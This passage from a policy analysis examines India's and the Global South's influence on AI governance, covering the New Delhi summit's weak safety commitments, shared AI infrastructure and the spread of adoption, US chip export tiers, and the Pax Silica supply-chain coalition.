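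After Paris, Ray warned that countries that stayed out risked isolating themselves. The United States and Britain did sign the New Delhi declaration, but that is weak evidence that she was right. The declaration contains only voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, so signing committed them to little. At the same summit, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright.

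Ray got a good part of what she wanted on access. The summit produced a voluntary charter on spreading affordable AI resources and a platform for helping countries copy each other's successful uses of AI. She had also made proposals on AI adoption and the workforce. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, at the summit.

She got less on safety. Safety remained one of seven themes, but Daily Excelsior's *Delhi declaration on AI impact adopted* lists it as "secure and trusted" AI, changed from "safe and trusted". The theme's main product was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. It could help small ministries that cannot write their own tests, but its use is voluntary. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) also reported a commitment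 to test AI across under-represented languages and cultures. This commitment comes closest to Ray's idea of safety and relates to the language barriers she described in 2021.

### Did the summits abandon safety?

Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation risks* quoted Cyrus Hodes complaining that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles and, he feared, from their agendas. Hodes co-founded AI Safety Connect, a group that ran safety events around the New Delhi summit. A guest on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast who had attended all four summits thought governments still underrated the risk of losing control of AI, although he did not want development to slow down.

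Others worried more about the summit's commercial focus. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described an event closer to a trade show than a policy conference, where American officials promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models. Vaishnaw said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. That is over 600 times the initial funding for Current AI. The two sums serve different purposes, and India does need data centres, but the comparison suggests that most of the money was going to infrastructure.

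Defenders of the development focus deny that one must choose between safety and growth. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argued that the next phase of AI depends on whether billions of people can use it safely, affordably and accountably. Devex's *The Global South demands a voice on AI at India summit* reported the view that a summit host in the Global South could help stop a few countries from setting the world's rules.

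Ray agrees with much of that defence but would want it to go further. A summit can put "safely" in the same sentence as "affordably" and still spend nearly all its effort on affordability. The New Delhi summit addressed safety through the Trusted AI Commons and the language testing, but it did not make safety a condition of the other six themes. Money for a farming project, for example, did not depend on checks of how the system performs in a drought.

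## What would give India and other developing countries real influence?

In 2026, Ray wrote less about who attends summits and more about what countries can build, whom they can train and which chips they can buy. In a January article for the Atlantic Council, *How India’s AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint*, she described India as positioning itself as a "shaper" of AI rather than a mere "adopter". But most of her proposals are about adoption, and she says little about how using AI widely would give a country a say over the rules.

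### Build the common parts once

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Ray wrote an article with Keyzom Ngodup Massally, who leads digital work at the UN Development Programme (UNDP), and Shalini Kapoor, chief strategist for data and AI at EkStep Foundation in India (Atlantic Council, 2026). They argued that AI usually fails to bring growth because organisations do not adopt it at scale, even when the models work. They wrote that most of the developing world is in "AI pilot purgatory".

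Their model divides the work into "verticals" and "horizontals". A vertical is a use of AI in one sector, such as rain advice for farmers or decision support for maternal health. Horizontals are the language models, voice interfaces, data pipelines, safeguards and affordable computing that many such uses need. The model extends the logic of digital public infrastructure to AI.

Some invented numbers illustrate the saving. Suppose every project needs a common layer that costs 8 and a specific part that costs 2.

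| Number of projects | Total cost if each builds its own layer | Total cost with one shared layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 |

Ten separate projects cost 10 × (8 + 2) = 100. With one shared layer, they cost 8 + (10 × 2) = 28. The layer saves nothing when only one project uses it, so somebody has to pay for it before most of its users exist.

The sum leaves out local adaptation. If each of the ten projects spent another 3 on fitting the layer to its own dialects and data, the total would rise to 58. If each spent another 7.2, the saving would disappear. Kapoor had already set out a fuller version of the model with Lall in *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale* (2026). They wrote that user needs, subject knowledge and measures of success stay tied to each project. They counted changes to jobs and workflows as a shared element, which seems optimistic,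 since a clinic and a tax office would have to change quite different things.

Upkeep is missing too. Sharing is probably still cheaper, since ten separate layers would also need maintenance, but a shared layer needs an owner with a steady budget. That owner would have power over the projects that use the layer, because raising the price, changing the terms or withdrawing it would hurt all ten at once.

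Both of the article's main examples began as specific uses and produced resources that others can use. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, created open speech models and datasets for 22 Indian languages, which a developer can use to build a voice service for farm advice. Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan startup, adapted a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, with data that included machine-generated text checked by Swahili experts. It then built a test of how well models understand Ugandan culture, which became part of the British government's official library of AI evaluations.

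The Ugandan test is the most interesting example of influence. A startup in a poor country helped decide what testers in a rich country can check, which gave Uganda a small amount of agenda-setting power without hosting a summit.

### Where does the 30 percent come from?

The February article says research indicates that "as much as 30 percent" of generative AI projects end after proof of concept, the stage at which a team shows that an idea can work. The figure almost certainly comes from the business research company Gartner (2024), which predicted in July 2024 that organisations would abandon at least 30 percent of such projects by the end of 2025. The article presents this forecast as a finding and turns Gartner's minimum into something like a maximum.

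Gartner was writing for businesses, whose problems differ from those of a district health office in Uganda, and it put the cost of deploying generative AI at $5 million to $20 million. Kapoor and Lall were more careful a month earlier, writing that Gartner "expects" companies to abandon a meaningful share of projects. They also cited research by IDC, another market research firm, that found most AI proofs of concept do not reach wide use. The general complaint about pilots is therefore plausible, but the 30 percent figure does not measure it.

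### A hundred pathways

Ray and her co-authors proposed a playbook that would record how countries built shared layers, what failed and what others could copy. A similar project followed within days on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, where a group that included Anthropic, the Gates Foundation, Kenya and UNDP set a target of 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) defines a pathway as a playbook plus a toolkit that the next adopter can use directly.

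The article probably did not cause the initiative. Kapoor's and Massally's employers both helped found it, and EkStep lists the article among the initiative's materials. The Observer Research Foundation, where Ray used to work, was also a founder.

EkStep's evidence comes from three farming services. The Indian state of Maharashtra had to bring together 30 partner organisations and took nine months to build MahaVISTAAR, which advises farmers. Ethiopia used that experience to build a comparable service in three months. Amul, an Indian dairy cooperative, then launched its own in three weeks.

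Those times are impressive, but they come from an organisation that promotes the approach, and the three jobs were not equally hard. A cooperative that already records two billion milk transactions a year starts with more data and probably needs agreement from fewer outside agencies. A fast launch also does not show whether the advice is good. But EkStep requires each toolkit to include safety tests, records of past failures and criteria for pausing a service. These requirements come closer than the summit's declaration did to Ray's view that safety belongs inside development projects.

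### Training people, and measuring the result

Ray's January article reports on a panel that the Atlantic Council held with the Indian embassy in Washington, and it ends with four actions for the summit. She presents them as following from the discussion. Two clearly come from a panellist's remarks, but the other two look more like her own additions.

| Action Ray proposed | Closest claim by a named speaker |
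| --- | --- |
| Put AI tools directly in students' hands and personalise teaching | None on teaching; Ajay Kumar of the Indian embassy described cheap computing for educational institutions |
| Create an "AI Diffusion Index" of real adoption | Peter Lovelock of Access Partnership, a consultancy, said governments rely on outdated labour data and need to measure AI's economic impact |
| Treat internet connections and cybersecurity as workforce issues | Nicole Isaac of Cisco, a network equipment company, said billions of people without reliable access are excluded from AI's benefits |
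| Make government the "first user" of new AI tools | None |

The list draws on a description of AI talent by Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. He described a pyramid with about ten thousand elite researchers at the top, mostly in the United States and China. Countries like India have a better chance lower down, among people who can apply AI to a particular trade.

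The index could give developing countries the most influence, because whoever designs it decides what counts as successful adoption. Part of the idea has made some progress. At the summit, leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, committed to improving how they measure AI's real economic use, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. That leaves much of the measuring to the companies, whereas Ray wanted governments to combine their own surveys with other sources.

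Ray offers no evidence that AI tools help students learn. When government is the first user of AI, a ministry that buys early can demand good terms and learn what to ask for, but it can also end up with ten years of records in one foreign company's system.

### Who can buy the chips?

Shared layers need computing power, over which India has much less control. Its public programme offers subsidised computing at about one-third of global prices, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. But the chips come from Nvidia and Google, as Bhandari (2026) points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. The American government can restrict the supply of these chips.

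The Biden administration tried to do so on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. Its Framework for AI Diffusion put countries into three tiers, as Bean describes in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. Companies based in Tier 1 countries, mostly close American allies, could buy as many advanced chips as they liked. Tier 3 included China, Russia and North Korea and could buy none. Tier 2 included India, Singapore, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

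Most countries were in Tier 2. Each got a fixed allocation equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could get more only by meeting strict conditions, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

In a 2025 article, Ray put India in the lowest tier. Her April 2026 article correctly puts it in Tier 2. Tier 2 was the lowest tier whose countries could buy advanced chips, which may be what she meant in 2025.

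The Carnegie Endowment reported that Indians mostly thought the rule would stop American companies from building data centres in India and make it harder to develop models there. An executive at an American chip company expected India to reach the cap soon. The limit would have been only about 17,000 of the newest chips, because each one counted as roughly three older ones. Ray wrote that India, the UAE and Singapore also resented the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier.

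Some American analysts saw a risk for Washington too. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that Tier 2 countries might turn to open-source models and "de-risk" from the United States, much as Western countries try to depend less on China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) still preferred a tier system, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. It also recommended using chips as leverage to get deals from undecided countries, which would worry a country in India's position.

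The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, so the caps never applied. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* cites damage to relations with Tier 2 countries and the burden of compliance as reasons. India's objections may have helped, but it is hard to know how much because American industry and closer allies also objected.

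### Pax Silica

The United States next set out to recruit partners. Pax Silica is a US-led coalition that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India was not among them, but it joined in February, on the last day of the New Delhi summit.

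Ray assessed the coalition in April 2026 in the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. She writes that it launched with eleven signatories, but the list in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign* shows that eleven was the total after India joined.

She thought the coalition differed from earlier American efforts. It seemed to choose members for what they could contribute, which in India's case meant engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals. It covered the whole supply chain, so a country was less likely to be a favoured partner for minerals but a second-class one for chips. It also promised an economic order that would benefit its members, which is more attractive than being told to avoid China.

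Ray was less impressed by the terms for foreign companies. Members get a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products, but their own companies, including Indian ones, appear unable to join the packages that the United States exports. At the New Delhi summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios announced a scheme to include partner countries' companies. The Commerce Department's guidance the next month did not mention it.

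She wanted three additions:

- **Minerals processing in producer countries.** Australia and India cannot supply all the minerals the coalition needs. Ray proposed a fund to build refineries where the minerals are mined, so that producers earn more than the price of raw ore.
- **Worker mobility.** She called for an agreement to let skilled workers move among members, with mutual recognition of qualifications and jointly funded training.
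- **Standards.** She thought common standards could make the coalition a "de facto global AI regulatory zone" and help companies sell in each other's markets.

The minerals fund would do the most for poorer countries, because refineries give a producer something to bargain with. Mobility is riskier for these countries. If the best engineers leave Bengaluru for Arizona and stay there, India will have paid to train another country's workforce. The joint funding Ray suggested would reduce that loss but not eliminate it. The benefit of standards depends on who writes them, and Ray does not say how a small member would take part in drafting them.

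Soon after the launch, Bean warned in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* that mines and chip factories need commitments of five to ten years, while the Trump administration had three left. He wanted Washington to spend its own money, for instance by guaranteeing to buy a foreign refinery's output for 20 years. Ray likewise wrote that members must see value in the coalition beyond the next three years.

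Pax Silica has since grown quickly, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026, including the EU, which signed in June. The Philippines joined in April and is to host the first infrastructure project, an industrial zone of about 16 square kilometres, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The zone is meant to draw on the country's minerals and electronics industry. At a hearing, Philippine senators heard forecasts of 200,000 direct jobs and about $70 billion in investment over ten years. If the zone refines minerals and the forecasts prove accurate, this goes some way towards what Ray asked for, but it is one project in one member country, not a general fund.

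### A say over the rules, or a bigger bill?

Membership in Pax Silica did not protect India from losing access to two US AI models in June 2026. On 12 June, almost four months after India joined, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models at the time. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Indian users lost access like everyone else, although India was Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* (2026).

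Less than two weeks later, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, Indian officials raised the danger of sudden restrictions. S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry received an assurance that the United States would not cut off technology it had already provided. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* quotes him calling this an "understanding". Membership gave India a quick, high-level hearing, but an understanding is easy to revoke, and Krishnan himself said a country needs at least three or four trusted suppliers.

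There is less evidence of influence over the rules. At the same summit, the State Department released the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries have signed. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment", which is close to the American position. Krishnan said that week that it was too early to regulate AI, so India's government already held a similar view. A member that wanted strict rules would be in a more awkward position.

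In November, India was one of ten countries to sign another declaration, on protecting sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups, including one on AI adoption in strategic sectors, but creates no binding obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). India had stayed outside the small group that organised the technical work on safety at the Seoul summit two years earlier, but it has joined this group and is the only one of the ten that is not a rich country. If Indian officials lead a working group or get their wording into its standards, Ray's hopes for the coalition will look much better founded.

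Membership alone seems to give a country less influence than being able to leave a supplier. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that real inclusion means being able to test models, regulate what the state buys, build datasets and get computing power. They recommend contract terms that prevent lock-in to one supplier. Ray and her co-authors want much the same when they ask for "open, interoperable" layers, but say less about what happens when a supplier pulls out.

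The degree of control depends heavily on the layer. Crane AI Labs can keep running its adapted copy of Google's model, and no export order could switch it off as the June directive switched off Fable 5. But Crane's model is tiny by current standards. For now, a country that wants sovereign AI has to decide which services can run on a weaker model it controls and which justify the risk of renting a stronger one.
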